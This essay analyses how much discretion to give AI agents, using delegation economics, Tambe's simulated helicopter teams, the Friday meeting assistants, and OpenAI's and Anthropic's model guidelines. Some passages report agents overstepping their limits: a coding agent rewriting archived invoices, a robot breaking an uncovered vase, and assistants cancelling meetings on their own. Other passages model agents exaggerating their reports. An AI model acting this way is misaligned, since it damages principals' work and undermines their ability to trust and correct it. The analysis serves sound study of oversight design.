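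The two authors see the same gaps in a reward function, the formula that scores an AI system's behaviour during training. They argue that designers should expect a reward function to be wrong somewhere instead of treating each error as an accident. In their main example, taken from earlier work on AI safety, a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and earns a reward for each box. Later someone puts a vase of water in its path. The reward doesn't cover vases, so the robot knocks it over. A human worker whose contract also covered only boxes would walk round the vase, because she knows she might have to pay for the damage, lose her job or her reputation, or feel ashamed. Law and custom add implied terms to her contract.

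Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution for AI will need outside norms of this kind. An AI agent would need to work out how the relevant community would judge an action in its context. They consider programming a list of norms into the machine as hopeless as writing a complete contract. If the boxes hold medical supplies for badly injured patients, for example, nobody may care about the vase, unless the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods. The agent would also have to give the community's judgement weight, so that expected condemnation counts against an action much as shame or the fear of dismissal does for a person.

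The proposal that agents should recognise human norms and give them weight predates today's language models. A model trained on a vast amount of human writing has been exposed to many of these norms, and it may well recognise that a company's copy of an invoice should match the customer's. That would provide much of the ability to recognise norms, but it wouldn't guarantee that the model gives them enough weight, since a model can describe a norm correctly and still rewrite the archived invoices. Norms are also more useful for preventing deviation than for preventing clashes. No custom determines whether the library or the billing service should convert a date, so an agent that follows norms could choose either.

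The same paper gives another argument against adding instructions, based on Holmström and Milgrom's work on jobs that combine several tasks. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, they may spend more time on test practice and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. A fixed salary can therefore work better than a bonus tied to the part of the job that is easy to measure. Similarly, if a principal judges the billing agent only by whether its tests pass, the agent may neglect whatever the tests leave out. Detailed instructions have the advantage of being easy to check, but judging agents by those checks can also distort their work.

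Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also speculate that Aghion and Tirole's model could apply to future AI systems that can act strategically. Such a system might respond to what it believes its overseer knows, as well as to how often the overseer has intervened. Designers would then have to weigh the overseer's need for information against the effect of that information on the system's work.

### Simulated pilots and their joint goals

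*Towards Flexible Teamwork* (Tambe, 1997) describes a working method for keeping agents with discretion from clashing, which the arguments above do not cover. The agents were programs made of hand-written rules that flew helicopters in a military training simulator. A company of up to eight received orders from its commander, flew to a holding point and waited while one or two scouts checked the position it would attack from. The rest then moved up, fired at the enemy and flew home together.

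At first, Tambe's group gave the pilots a specific plan for each situation in which they had to coordinate. Under one plan, a scout had to tell the waiting helicopters when it had finished scouting. This worked for two or three pilots facing few enemies. As the teams grew and human pilots designed more complex missions for them, the plans failed in unexpected ways. Tambe lists nine failures from demonstrations and exercises in 1995 and 1996, six of which appear below with his remedies.

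| What went wrong | What the redesigned agents do |
|---|---|
| The commander broke off a fight and flew home alone | Tells the company that the engagement is over before leaving |
| One pilot finished reading its orders early and left without the others | Waits until every member has confirmed the mission |
| Pilots busy with other tasks lost the commander's instructions | The leader repeats a request until the members confirm it |
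| The only scout crashed, and the company waited indefinitely for its report | Works out that the mission has failed and returns to base |
| The orders named no scout, and the company waited indefinitely | Another group takes over the scouting |
| A pilot destroyed an enemy vehicle but told nobody, so the company planned a needless detour | Tells the company that the detour is unnecessary |

The group first tried adding more coordination plans. But they had no general way to foresee failures, so they could only write each new plan after something had gone wrong in a run. New failures kept appearing as the missions became more complex, and plans written for helicopters were of little use for any other job. Tambe attributed the problem to what the agents represented. Each pilot's program described its own activities and included its teammates only in the coordination plans. A pilot could not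 tell that "engage the enemy" was something the whole company did together, while hiding behind a hill was something it did alone.

The replacement, called STEAM, represents the team's goals explicitly. It builds on the theory of joint intentions by the researchers Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, in which a team has a joint commitment to a goal when three conditions hold. First, all members believe that they haven't yet reached the goal, and each knows that the others believe this. Second, all of them want to reach it, and each knows this about the others too. Third, each member must keep pursuing the goal until they all know that it is achieved, impossible or no longer relevant. A member who privately discovers that it is over must instead make sure that the others learn this. The commander who flew home alone broke this last rule. STEAM needs no special instruction about commanders leaving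 fights, because the duty to tell the others follows from having a joint goal.

Requiring agents to share everything would swamp the team with messages, so STEAM's agents decide whether each message is worth sending. Let *τ* be the probability that teammates don't already know a fact, *C*<sub>m</sub> the harm from the confusion if they don't know it, and *C*<sub>c</sub> the burden of sending a message. An agent sends the message when *τC*<sub>m</sub> is greater than *C*<sub>c</sub>. Suppose *C*<sub>c</sub> is 1 and there is a 5 per cent chance that the others have missed something the pilot saw. If it is a landmark on the route and *C*<sub>m</sub> is 5, the expected loss is 0.25 and the pilot stays silent. For an enemy tank, *C*<sub>m</sub> might be 100, which raises the expected loss to 5, so the pilot reports it. (The real agents used only the values low, medium and high.) When an agent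 is unsure whether an event matters, the calculation also includes the nuisance of a false alarm. The agent can then report a possible threat without telling everyone to abandon the plan.

Tambe tested this rule with three versions of a four-helicopter team under six sets of conditions. Balanced agents weighed whether to send each message, cautious agents always sent it, and reckless agents sent it only when silence would be very harmful. The balanced and cautious teams completed the mission every time, but the cautious team sent 10 to 20 times as many messages. The reckless team failed. In a separate task, where helicopters escorted transports, a reckless team succeeded with only one or two messages when the transports were on time. It failed when Tambe made them arrive late, and the balanced team's extra messages helped in that case.

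The system could also be reused for other tasks. Its 283 teamwork rules were enough for the escort task without additions, and 110 of them were reused for a team of simulated footballers. The helicopter teams took part in about ten large exercises, and the experts who judged them were pleased. But Tambe never compared the new system with the old plans on the same missions. He reports that it avoided almost all the earlier failures in test runs, and estimates that it could have taken hundreds of special-case plans to reproduce its communication decisions. Unreliable radio remained a problem, because no pilot can be certain that its last message got through.

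The pilots also had less discretion than a defender of this position might want. Human experts defined the missions, and the agents could choose only manoeuvres already in their programs. Before any step that involved the whole team, all members had to commit to it, and the leader decided if they disagreed. Tambe considered this commitment important because agents that pursue a shared goal in different ways can cancel each other's work. In the date job, the library agent and the billing agent would have had to agree on where to convert the date before either changed anything. After that, neither would have needed instructions about when to communicate.

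### Understanding the intent and sharing it

The main difficulty with delegated discretion is that it assumes the agent understands and shares the principal's goals. Tambe could assume both because he wrote the team's goals into the programs. In Aghion and Tirole's model, delegation is worthwhile only when the two parties' aims overlap enough. The agent that rewrote the archive had local information and initiative, but both made the damage worse because it had misunderstood the purpose.

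Defenders reply that a principal can reduce this problem before handing over the work. Aghion and Tirole mention that recruiting and training can bring a subordinate's aims closer to the principal's. Field Grade Leader's *The Commander's Intent in Mission Command*, an essay on a blog about military leadership, makes a similar point about armies, where training gives soldiers "a common upbringing to fall back on when forces are separated". AI offers some advantages here, since a company can try a model on a hundred old jobs before trusting it with a new one, and can then run many copies of the exact model it tested, while an army can't copy an officer who did well in an exercise.

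An agent can't learn from selection or training why this customer complained or what its teammates are doing today. The principal has to supply that context in the brief and keep it up to date. The fuller briefs in Lan and colleagues' search system supplied such context. Context helps most when an agent would do the right thing if it knew the purpose, as in the archive case.

Bias is harder to deal with. Training is the obvious remedy, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the reward used to train an agent is also an incomplete contract, and they call errors in it "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". Tests can miss bias too, because they cover only situations that somebody anticipated, and the case for discretion rests on unanticipated ones. A defender can answer that the agent doesn't have to be perfect, since an overlap of a little more than 0.75 was enough in the numerical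 example, but a principal rarely knows the actual overlap.

A principal can start by delegating decisions that it can reverse. Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement in which the agent acts without asking, and the principal steps in afterwards when letting the decision stand would do more harm than intervening. This suits a change to source code, which an engineer can undo in minutes, but not an invoice that has already gone to a customer.

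## The case for discretion within bounds

A principal who can't reverse an agent's decision can instead rule out some choices beforehand and leave the rest to the agent. In the date job, the brief that combined intent with bounds let the billing agent convert dates however it liked but barred it from changing stored records. Defenders of this third position agree with Hayek that the agent often knows more than the principal, but they also expect bias or misunderstanding to make its choices differ somewhat from what the principal wants. Some experiments with AI teams find that intermediate freedom works best, but the clearest argument comes from economic theory, which shows where to set a limit.

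### Where to put the limit

In work published in 1977 and 1984, the economist Bengt Holmström studied a principal who depends on a better-informed agent and can't use payments to correct the agent's bias. The principal can only set in advance which decisions the agent may make.

Suppose a research agent must decide how many web searches to make before it answers a question. The right number depends on how hard the question is, which the agent discovers as it works and the principal can't see. Let *θ* be the right number in hundreds, and suppose it is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The agent tends to search too long, as Anthropic's early lead agents did, so it aims at *θ* + *b*, where *b* is its bias. If the agent makes *d* hundred searches, the principal's loss is (*d* − *θ*)², so doubling the error quadruples the loss.

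If the principal fixes the number, its best choice is 50 searches, and the average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. If the agent chooses freely, it always overshoots by *b*, and the loss is *b*². With a bias of 20 searches, *b* is 0.2 and the loss is 0.040, less than half the loss under the fixed instruction. Free choice has the lower loss until *b* reaches about 0.29.

Now suppose the principal sets a cap, *c*. The agent makes *θ* + *b* searches when that is below the cap, and otherwise stops at *c*. The average loss is

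*b*²(*c* − *b*) + [*b*³ + (1 − *c*)³]/3

The first term is the loss on easier questions, where the agent overshoots as before, and the second is the loss on questions where it reaches the cap. The total loss is smallest when *c* = 1 − *b*, and it then equals *b*² − 4*b*³/3 for any *b* up to 1/2. For a bias of 20 searches, the best cap is 80 searches, and the loss falls to 0.029.

With that cap, the agent still runs 50 searches on a question that needs 30, but on a question that needs 70 it runs 80 instead of 90. On a question that needs 95, it stops too early, at 80, but the error of 15 is still smaller than the 20 extra searches a free agent would have made. The cap affects questions that need between 60 and 100 searches, and the principal would choose 80 if it knew only that a question was in that range. In effect, the principal gives a fixed instruction for hard questions and leaves the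 easier ones to the agent.

The best cap falls as the bias grows. Anesi and Seidmann (2009) explain in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* that the permitted range shrinks to a single decision once the bias is large enough. In the search example this happens when *b* is 0.5, because the cap is then 50 searches and the agent always reaches it. An agent with no bias needs no cap, so detailed instructions and complete freedom are the two ends of Holmström's solution. Anesi and Seidmann also cite a 1991 proof by Melumad and Shibano that no other mechanism does better for the principal than the best set of permitted decisions.

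### Asking for a report instead

A principal could also keep the decision and ask the agent how hard the question is. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, compared this arrangement with letting the agent decide. But an agent that wants to search longer has a reason to exaggerate. The principal knows this and discounts the agent's reports, so only vague ones remain credible.

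A 1982 model by Crawford and Sobel shows how vague the agent's reports become. When *b* is 0.2, the agent can credibly report only whether a question needs fewer or more than 10 searches. The principal then assigns 5 searches if the agent reports fewer and 55 if it reports more. An agent whose question needs exactly 10 would like to make 30, which is midway between 5 and 55, so it is indifferent between the two reports. With an easier question it prefers 5, and with a harder one it prefers 55, so it reports truthfully. The average loss is (0.1³ + 0.9³)/12, or 0.061. Once *b* reaches 0.25, no report is credible and the principal might as well use the fixed instruction.

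| Arrangement | Loss at *b* = 0.1 | Loss at *b* = 0.2 | Loss at *b* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed instruction | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Agent reports, principal decides | 0.031 | 0.061 | 0.083 |
| Free choice | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.090 |
| Choice up to the best cap | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.054 |

At a bias of 0.1, the cap hardly improves on free choice. At 0.3, free choice does worse than the fixed instruction, but choice under a cap does better than both. The result at 0.3 is the strongest case for bounds, because an agent too biased for free choice can still have knowledge worth using.

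Dessein shows that a principal generally prefers delegating to asking for a report, as long as the conflict of interest isn't too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. The case for delegating therefore weakens when the principal knows more. If the principal already knew that a question needed between 25 and 75 searches, the fixed instruction would lose only about 0.021, and it would no longer make sense to give free choice to an agent with a bias of 0.2. Dessein also found that keeping a veto typically leaves the principal worse off, unless the conflict is extreme.

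These results assume that the principal can't check the report. A coding agent can often prove what it has found, for example by quoting the line that builds the invoice numbers. *Delegation and Communication* (Arve and Honryo, 2015) analyses an agent that can reveal the true state before it and the principal decide jointly. In the model, the agent always reveals the state, because otherwise the principal would draw its own conclusions from the silence. The joint decision is *θ* + *ab*, where *a* is the weight given to the agent's wishes, from 0 to 1. The loss is therefore (*ab*)². At *b* = 0.2, this is smaller than the loss under the best cap if *a* is below about 0.86.

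So asking works well when the agent brings evidence and the principal really decides. If the principal approves whatever the agent proposes, *a* equals 1 and the loss is the same as under free choice. Arve and Honryo find that the more likely the principal is to be available, the smaller the set of decisions it should delegate, so an agent working overnight with nobody to ask should have wider bounds than one whose principal answers within a minute.

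### An unbiased agent that misreads

An agent that shares the principal's aims exactly can still misjudge the situation. Suppose an agent's estimate of *θ* has a random error with mean zero and variance *σ*². The loss under free choice then rises from *b*² to *b*² + *σ*².

If an unbiased agent's estimate is 30 searches too high half the time and 30 too low the other half, free choice leads to a loss of 0.090, the same as with a bias of 0.3. The principal would do better to fix the number at 50, and better still to set a minimum of 30 searches and a maximum of 70, which reduces the loss to 0.054. A biased agent needed only one limit, but this one needs both because a very high estimate is more likely than a moderate one to be too high, and a very low estimate is more likely to be too low.

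If an agent knew how often it was wrong, it could move its estimates towards the middle, and free choice would never be worse than the fixed instruction. But Tomašev and colleagues warn that current AI models tend to be overconfident even when they are wrong. A principal therefore needs to know how reliably an agent judges its situation, as well as whether it shares the principal's aims.

### What the model leaves out

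In Holmström's model, the principal knows the size and direction of the agent's bias. Most principals have to guess, but setting the limit moderately too loose does little harm. In the search example with a bias of 20, a cap of 90 instead of 80 raises the loss only from 0.029 to 0.031. A cap of 60 raises it to 0.040, which cancels the whole advantage over free choice. A principal who is unsure of the bias should therefore lean towards the looser cap, at least when a very large error can't do much more harm than the squared loss implies.

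The model also assumes a continuous range of situations. Anesi and Seidmann studied the same problem with a limited number of situations and found that the principal may need to forbid compromises as well as extremes. Their example is a jury that would rather convict than fail to reach a verdict. If jurors suspect murder but can't agree that the defendant committed it, they may settle on manslaughter. The judge therefore tells them to convict on the lesser charge only if they agree that manslaughter took place.

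Suppose a search question needs either no searches, because the answer is already in a file, or 100. An agent with a bias of 20 that may choose only 0 or 100 gets both cases right. When the answer is in the file, it would like to make 20 searches, but it chooses 0 because that is closer to 20 than 100 is. If it may choose any number up to 80, it makes 20 searches in the easy case and 80 in the hard one, and is wrong both times. In the date job, a principal might let a service convert either all its dates or none, because a half-converted service is most likely to mix incompatible formats.

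Above all, the model leaves out other agents. The principal's loss depends only on one decision and one fact about the world, so the model can't describe the clash between the library agent and the billing agent. Even with tighter limits on how much each could change, neither agent would have known where to convert the date. Economists have since extended the model to two agents whose decisions have to fit together.

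### Bounds that move during the work

In Holmström's model, the principal sets the limits once, before the agent learns anything. A principal who stays in contact can widen or tighten them as the work proceeds, which researchers call adjustable autonomy. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) describe how adjustable autonomy went wrong in a system that managed their research group's meetings, and how they fixed it. The agents used the same teamwork rules as the simulated helicopter teams Tambe had built earlier.

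Each researcher had a software assistant called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, order lunch and volunteer its user to give a talk. Its hardest task was judging whether the user would reach a meeting on time. The user usually knew best, but constant questions were a nuisance, and the other attendees sat in the meeting room while Friday waited for an answer.

In the first version, Friday learned from its user's past answers when to ask and when to act. Once it had asked, it waited indefinitely, so colleagues turned up and wasted their time. The researchers added a limit of five minutes, after which Friday decided for itself. Several failures followed:

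- One Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director after generalising too far from its training examples.
- Another cancelled the group's weekly meeting because its user hadn't answered in time.
- A third delayed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation he didn't want to give.

The researchers concluded that a single handover of control was too rigid. They replaced it with a "transfer-of-control strategy", a planned sequence of steps that can pass the decision back and forth and rearrange the team's schedule to gain time. For example, Friday might ask the user, delay the meeting by 15 minutes if there is no reply, wait a little longer, and then decide. Friday compares sequences by weighing the quality of each party's decision, the chance of an answer, the inconvenience to everyone who is waiting, and the disruption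 from changing the schedule.

The result includes a rule for when to stop waiting. If the user's decision would be worth 10 and Friday's own would be worth 6, Friday should take the decision back once it expects further waiting to reduce the team's payoff by more than 4. Delaying the meeting helps most when the chance of an answer is moderate. Extra time achieves little if the user is very unlikely to reply, and is unnecessary if a reply is about to arrive. The researchers proved that no sequence is best in all situations. For example, asking, waiting five minutes and then acting works well when Friday's judgement is nearly as good as the user's, but very badly when the user's is ten times better.

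Users could also set fixed bounds. Some prohibited Friday from moving meetings to lunchtime, and others prohibited it from acting alone in particular circumstances. The planning software then ruled out earlier steps that might have led to a forbidden situation, because an instruction such as "don't cancel the meeting" is of little use if the agent can first make cancellation unavoidable.

Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. Most users had about half their meetings delayed or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of those changes on its own. Scerri and colleagues report that the new version consistently made sensible choices about when to act. The result is encouraging, but the users included the system's designers, and a late meeting does limited harm.

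### Matching authority to the task

Friday had to choose among four kinds of decision that its designers knew well, but a lead agent may assign tasks that nobody has assigned before. Tomašev and colleagues propose that the lead agent should use the properties of the task to set each agent's authority and how closely to monitor it. Their "atomic execution" and "open-ended delegation" closely match Falcone and Castelfranchi's closed and open delegation. Tomašev and colleagues list eleven task properties, and the six below bear most directly on the choice between the two kinds of delegation.

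| Property of the task | What it implies for authority and monitoring |
|---|---|
| Criticality | The more serious a failure would be, the more accurate and expensive the oversight should be |
| Uncertainty | People step in when a problem arises, instead of at preset checkpoints |
| Verifiability | If software can check the result, the principal needs little trust; open-ended research needs a trusted agent or laborious review |
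| Reversibility | Actions that nobody can undo, such as sending an email or deleting a database, need stricter control than drafts |
| Contextuality | Tasks that require a lot of private information should not go to agents with a low level of trust |
| Subjectivity | If success is a matter of taste, a person has to state preferences and give repeated feedback |

How a lead agent should divide a job also depends on how well the results can be checked. If nobody can check a part precisely enough, Tomašev and colleagues would have the lead agent keep dividing it until each piece fits an available check, such as an automated test. Before work starts, the parties should also agree on how often the agent reports and what private data it may see.

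Authority can then change for reasons outside the agent's control, as when the principal alters the task or an outside service fails. It can also change because the agent exceeds its budget, stops responding or produces a result that fails a check, in which case the lead agent may move the work elsewhere. Switching takes extra work, since another agent has to take over a half-done task. For short, routine tasks, negotiating and checking could take more effort than the task is worth, so the proposal lets such tasks bypass the whole procedure.

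The paper proposes a design but doesn't test it with an experiment, and it doesn't rank the properties when they conflict. For example, the billing service's code is easy to reverse and test, which suggests wide discretion, but the invoices the service sends are final. A principal could let the agent edit the code freely but require approval before the new code goes live.

The paper's account of authority raises a second difficulty. Tomašev and colleagues recommend a steeper "authority gradient", a larger gap in standing between the two parties, for irreversible tasks. But they also describe research from aviation and medicine in which steep gradients stopped junior staff from voicing concerns, and they expect AI agents to be reluctant to challenge a request. If the billing agent assumes it can't question its brief, stricter control makes the faulty invoice numbers less likely to be discovered.

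One proposal is to limit the "zone of indifference", the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without critical thought. When one agent delegates to a second and the second to a third, a small misunderstanding at the top can pass through the whole chain because each instruction looks permissible. Under this proposal, agents would notice when a permitted request is ambiguous in its context, and then question it or ask a human to confirm it. That is a sensible aim, but it relies on the agents' judgement, and the principal wanted bounds because of doubts about that judgement.

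### What two laboratories ask of their models

Developers also set bounds before any principal writes a brief. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave, requires the model and the user to share a clear "scope of autonomy". The scope covers which sub-goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when the model must pause for clarification or approval. If a user asks for flights and a hotel for a business trip to London, the model might propose a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline, and book nothing until the user agrees.

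The model may not leave the agreed scope, even if doing so seems best for the user. It has to ask if it can't finish the task within the scope, or if a wider one would produce a much better result. Each scope has a time limit, after which the model stops until someone confirms a new scope. Within the scope, the model should prefer actions that are easy to reverse, and it might make a backup or do a trial run before an irreversible step. OpenAI also warns against scopes so narrow that users have to confirm trivial steps, because people may get used to approving everything. In Arve and Honryo's terms, the weight of the agent's wishes would then approach 1.

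OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August 2026 update to the Model Spec. None of the listed changes concern autonomy, though the notes also mention a few small edits without describing them.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) contrasts two ways to guide a model: giving it clear rules and decision procedures, or cultivating good judgement and sound values that it can apply in context. In its announcement of the document, Anthropic argues that models need to understand the reasons for the behaviour it wants, and that to handle new situations well they should "apply broad principles rather than mechanically following specific rules". It grants that specific rules and bright lines sometimes have advantages, such as making a model's actions more predictable.

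Anthropic nevertheless keeps some fixed limits, which it calls hard constraints. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, the blogger thezvi quotes its reason for wanting the model's ethics to work within them, which is that it worries its efforts to give Claude good enough values will fail. Although Anthropic prefers judgement, its argument for bounds resembles Holmström's, because in both the principal limits the agent when it can't be sure that the agent's aims match its own.

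The two texts differ mainly in emphasis. OpenAI also asks its models to look beyond literal wording to intent, and Anthropic also issues specific guidelines on some subjects. But OpenAI's text is more definite about the date job. A billing agent under the full procedure should report the faulty invoice numbers and ask for permission to repair them, because a repair lies outside its scope. An agent told only to "Get rid of the ambiguous dates in our software" should settle what that covers before it rewrites an archive. A model that relies more on judgement might well do the same, but a principal could be less sure of it beforehand. Both documents describe what the companies want, and OpenAI says its production models do not yet fully match its specification.

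The Model Spec also requires sub-agents to work under the same scope as the agent that delegates to them. This stops an agent from escaping a limit by passing the work on, but it doesn't settle how a team should share the limit. If a principal allows 80 searches and three agents each treat that as their own allowance, the team can make 240, so a team's budget has to cover the total.

### When a bound misses something

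Critics from either side can object that bounds are themselves rules. A bound such as "Leave stored records as they are" protects the archive only because somebody thought of stored records. The robot that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe broke a vase that its reward function didn't cover, and a list of prohibitions could omit the vase just as easily. By this reasoning, principals who can't foresee enough to write complete instructions can't write complete bounds either.

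Defenders can reply that setting bounds takes less foresight than writing a procedure. A lead agent writing a procedure has to know the right action in each situation. The principal could set the cap on searches with a rough idea of the agent's bias and of how much questions vary, without knowing how hard any particular question was.

The wording of a bound also determines what happens when its author overlooks something. An agent given a list of prohibitions may do anything the list omits, whereas an agent given a list of permissions may do only what is listed. "Edit only the component assigned to you" therefore protects even a payroll system the lead agent doesn't know about. Security engineers call granting only the necessary permissions the principle of least privilege, and OpenAI cites it as the model for its scopes. An oversight in a list of permissions usually leads to a needless question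 or a delay. That is preferable when the alternative is a damaged archive, but not when waiting does serious harm, as it did near Bihac.

Ordinary software can also enforce many permissions. A coding agent without access to the archive can't rewrite it, whatever it believes the goal is. OpenAI suggests recording scopes in a partly structured form, with fields for permitted tools, maximum cost and latest time, so that a platform can enforce them. It is much harder for software to enforce "do whatever is reasonable", or to check whether an agent has understood the reason for a task.

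The reply is weaker when an agent causes harm without touching anything forbidden. The library agent stayed within its permission by editing only its own component, but its change reached every program that called the date function. To limit such effects on other agents' work, the principal would have to know which components depend on one another, or the agents would have to find out and tell each other.

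## Does interdependence call for central instruction?

A lead agent that had read both components could have saved the invoices by deciding where to convert the date. The library agent and the billing agent could also have settled it with one message. Coleman's argument about bombers and tankers suggests that using a lead agent becomes more attractive as the parts of a job depend more on one another. Economists have examined this idea in formal models, where whether it holds depends mostly on what the central decision-maker knows and what the agents care about.

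### Two halves of a manual

In *Economic theory of teams* (1972), Marschak and Radner founded the study of groups whose members share a goal but know different things. The library agent and the billing agent were such a group. The following worked example is in their style, and its numbers don't describe any real system.

Suppose two agents each write half of a user manual and must choose how technical to make it. The company's usual style counts as 0, and higher numbers are more technical. The level that would best suit the first half is *θ*<sub>1</sub>, and the level that would best suit the second is *θ*<sub>2</sub>. Each agent learns only its own value, from the material it reads. Both values have mean 0 and variance 1, and neither gives any clue to the other. If the agents write at levels *d*<sub>1</sub> and *d*<sub>2</sub>, the loss is

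(*d*<sub>1</sub> − *θ*<sub>1</sub>)² + (*d*<sub>2</sub> − *θ*<sub>2</sub>)² + 2*δ*(*d*<sub>1</sub> − *d*<sub>2</sub>)²

The first two terms measure how badly each half suits its subject. The third measures how much trouble readers have adjusting between the halves, and *δ* is the degree of interdependence. *Quadratic Teams, Information Economics, and Aggregate Planning* (Kriebel, 1968) applies squared losses of this kind to a practical problem, with a worked example on scheduling production and employment in a paint factory.

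A center that knows both values can choose the two levels together. It keeps their average equal to the average of *θ*<sub>1</sub> and *θ*<sub>2</sub>, so it only has to choose the gap between the levels, *D* = *d*<sub>1</sub> − *d*<sub>2</sub>. Let *T* = *θ*<sub>1</sub> − *θ*<sub>2</sub>. The loss is then (*D* − *T*)²/2 + 2*δD*². It is smallest when *D* = *T*/(1 + 4*δ*), where it equals 2*δT*²/(1 + 4*δ*). Since *T*² averages 2, the expected loss is 4*δ*/(1 + 4*δ*).

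Now suppose there is no center and the agents can't communicate, but each knows that a mismatch bothers readers. Each agent moves only a fraction *k* of the way from the usual style to the level that suits its own half. The expected loss is 2(1 − *k*)² from poor fit plus 4*δk*² from mismatch. The best *k* is 1/(1 + 2*δ*), which gives an expected loss of 4*δ*/(1 + 2*δ*).

The other two arrangements are simpler. If both agents follow a fixed instruction to use the usual style, the halves always match, but each fits its subject badly, so the expected loss is 1 + 1 = 2. If the agents ignore each other, each half fits its subject perfectly, but the mismatch between them leads to an expected loss of 4*δ*.

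| Arrangement | Expected loss | At *δ* = 0.25 | At *δ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center that knows both values | 4*δ*/(1 + 4*δ*) | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Agents that allow for mismatch | 4*δ*/(1 + 2*δ*) | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Fixed common instruction | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Agents that ignore each other | 4*δ* | 1 | 4 |

At *δ* = 1, agents that ignore each other lose twice as much as agents under the fixed instruction. But agents with the same freedom lose only 1.33 if each moves a third of the way, and their loss stays below 2 however large *δ* becomes, provided they move less as it grows. So interdependence alone doesn't make a rule necessary. Discretion fails here when the agents disregard the mismatch, and a sentence in the brief might prevent that, such as "Stay fairly close to our usual style, because people read both halves."

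The center does best in the table because it knows both values. Suppose its information misses a fraction *r* of the variance in each. Its expected loss at *δ* = 1 is then 0.80 + 1.20*r*, so it does better than the agents only if *r* is below 0.44. This limit is 0.11 at *δ* = 0.25 and [2*δ*/(1 + 2*δ*)]² in general, which approaches 1 as *δ* grows. Coleman's intuition is therefore right in one respect, since the more a mismatch matters, the less a center needs to know to do better than the agents. But a center that knows nothing can only issue the fixed instruction, which never does better than agents that allow for each other.

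The comparison also changes if the agents can talk. If each tells the other its value, both can calculate what an informed center would have chosen, and the loss falls to 0.80 without a center. One-way communication also helps, but less. Suppose the second agent reads the first agent's finished half before starting its own. At *δ* = 1, the second agent should then move a third of the way from the first agent's level towards its own value, and the first, knowing this, should move 60 per cent of the way towards *θ*<sub>1</sub>. The expected loss is 1.07.

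The manual has a usual style that both agents can lean towards, but they can't compromise on the date conversion, because exactly one of them has to do it. If each agent tosses a coin, exactly one will do the conversion half the time. A center that had read neither component could solve the problem by naming one of the agents, and a standing rule that shared libraries handle dates would work equally well. A center can therefore break ties even when it knows too little to tell either agent how to do its part.

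Most team problems are also harder to solve than the manual example. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* cites Radner's result that simple proportional rules can be optimal when losses are squared and the unknowns follow a bell curve. It also cites Tsitsiklis and Athans's proof that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. A lead agent therefore can't count on working out the best rule for every subordinate in advance, even if they all share its aims.

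### Divisions that exaggerate

In the manual example, neither agent has any reason to mislead the other or the center. Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008), in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, dropped that assumption. They model a company with two divisions, such as the regional units of a multinational. The company saves money if both regions sell similar products, but each region sells more if its products suit local tastes. The profit of Division 1 is

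*π*<sub>1</sub> = *K*<sub>1</sub> − (*d*<sub>1</sub> − *θ*<sub>1</sub>)² − *δ*(*d*<sub>1</sub> − *d*<sub>2</sub>)²

*K*<sub>1</sub> is the most Division 1 could earn, *θ*<sub>1</sub> describes its local conditions, and *d*<sub>1</sub> and *d*<sub>2</sub> are the two divisions' product decisions. Division 2 has a matching formula. Adding the two divisions' losses gives the same expression as in the manual example, so the results are directly comparable.

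Each manager sees only the conditions in his own division. Manager 1 maximises *λπ*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − *λ*)*π*<sub>2</sub>, and Manager 2 maximises *λπ*<sub>2</sub> + (1 − *λ*)*π*<sub>1</sub>. The bias *λ* lies between 1/2, where a manager cares equally about both divisions, and 1, where he cares only about his own. Headquarters wants the highest total profit but sees neither division's conditions.

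The company can only choose who decides. Under centralisation, both managers send reports to headquarters, which makes both decisions. Under decentralisation, the managers send each other messages and then each make their own decision at the same time. Nobody can check what a manager claims or promise beforehand how they will respond to it.

A manager in this position exaggerates. If local conditions call for a product somewhat different from the usual one, he claims that they call for a very different one. With true conditions *θ*, he would like headquarters to believe (1 + *b*<sub>C</sub>)*θ* and the other manager to believe (1 + *b*<sub>D</sub>)*θ*, where

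*b*<sub>C</sub> = (2*λ* − 1)*δ*/(*λ* + *δ*)

*b*<sub>D</sub> = (2*λ* − 1)(*λ* + *δ*)/[*λ*(1 − *λ*) + *δ*]

As with the search agent's reports on difficulty, only a range is credible, and the ranges widen as conditions become more unusual. On average, a fraction *b*/(3 + 4*b*) of the variance remains unknown to the listener. The table gives the values for managers with a bias of 0.75, who care three times as much about their own division as about the other.

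| *δ* | If the truth is 1, manager wants headquarters to believe | Variance headquarters fails to learn | If the truth is 1, manager wants other division to believe | Variance other division fails to learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.13 | 3.6% | 2.14 | 15.1% |
| 1 | 1.29 | 6.9% | 1.74 | 12.4% |
| 4 | 1.42 | 9.0% | 1.57 | 10.8% |

As coordination becomes more important (as *δ* rises), managers' reports to headquarters become less accurate, while communication between the divisions improves. Headquarters wants the two products to match more closely than either manager does. As *δ* rises, headquarters moves both decisions further towards a compromise and gives less weight to each division's own conditions. A manager who expects this exaggerates more to get what he wants.

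When the divisions communicate directly, each manager pays too little attention to matching the other. As *δ* rises, a mismatch also hurts his own profit more, so he listens more carefully and adjusts willingly. The other manager then has less to gain from exaggerating. Headquarters still gets more accurate information than the divisions get from each other, but its advantage shrinks towards zero.

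Each manager also has the advantage of knowing his own conditions exactly. He depends on vague messages only for the other division's conditions, while headquarters depends on them for both. If the managers' bias is small, this advantage can outweigh their weaker concern for coordination.

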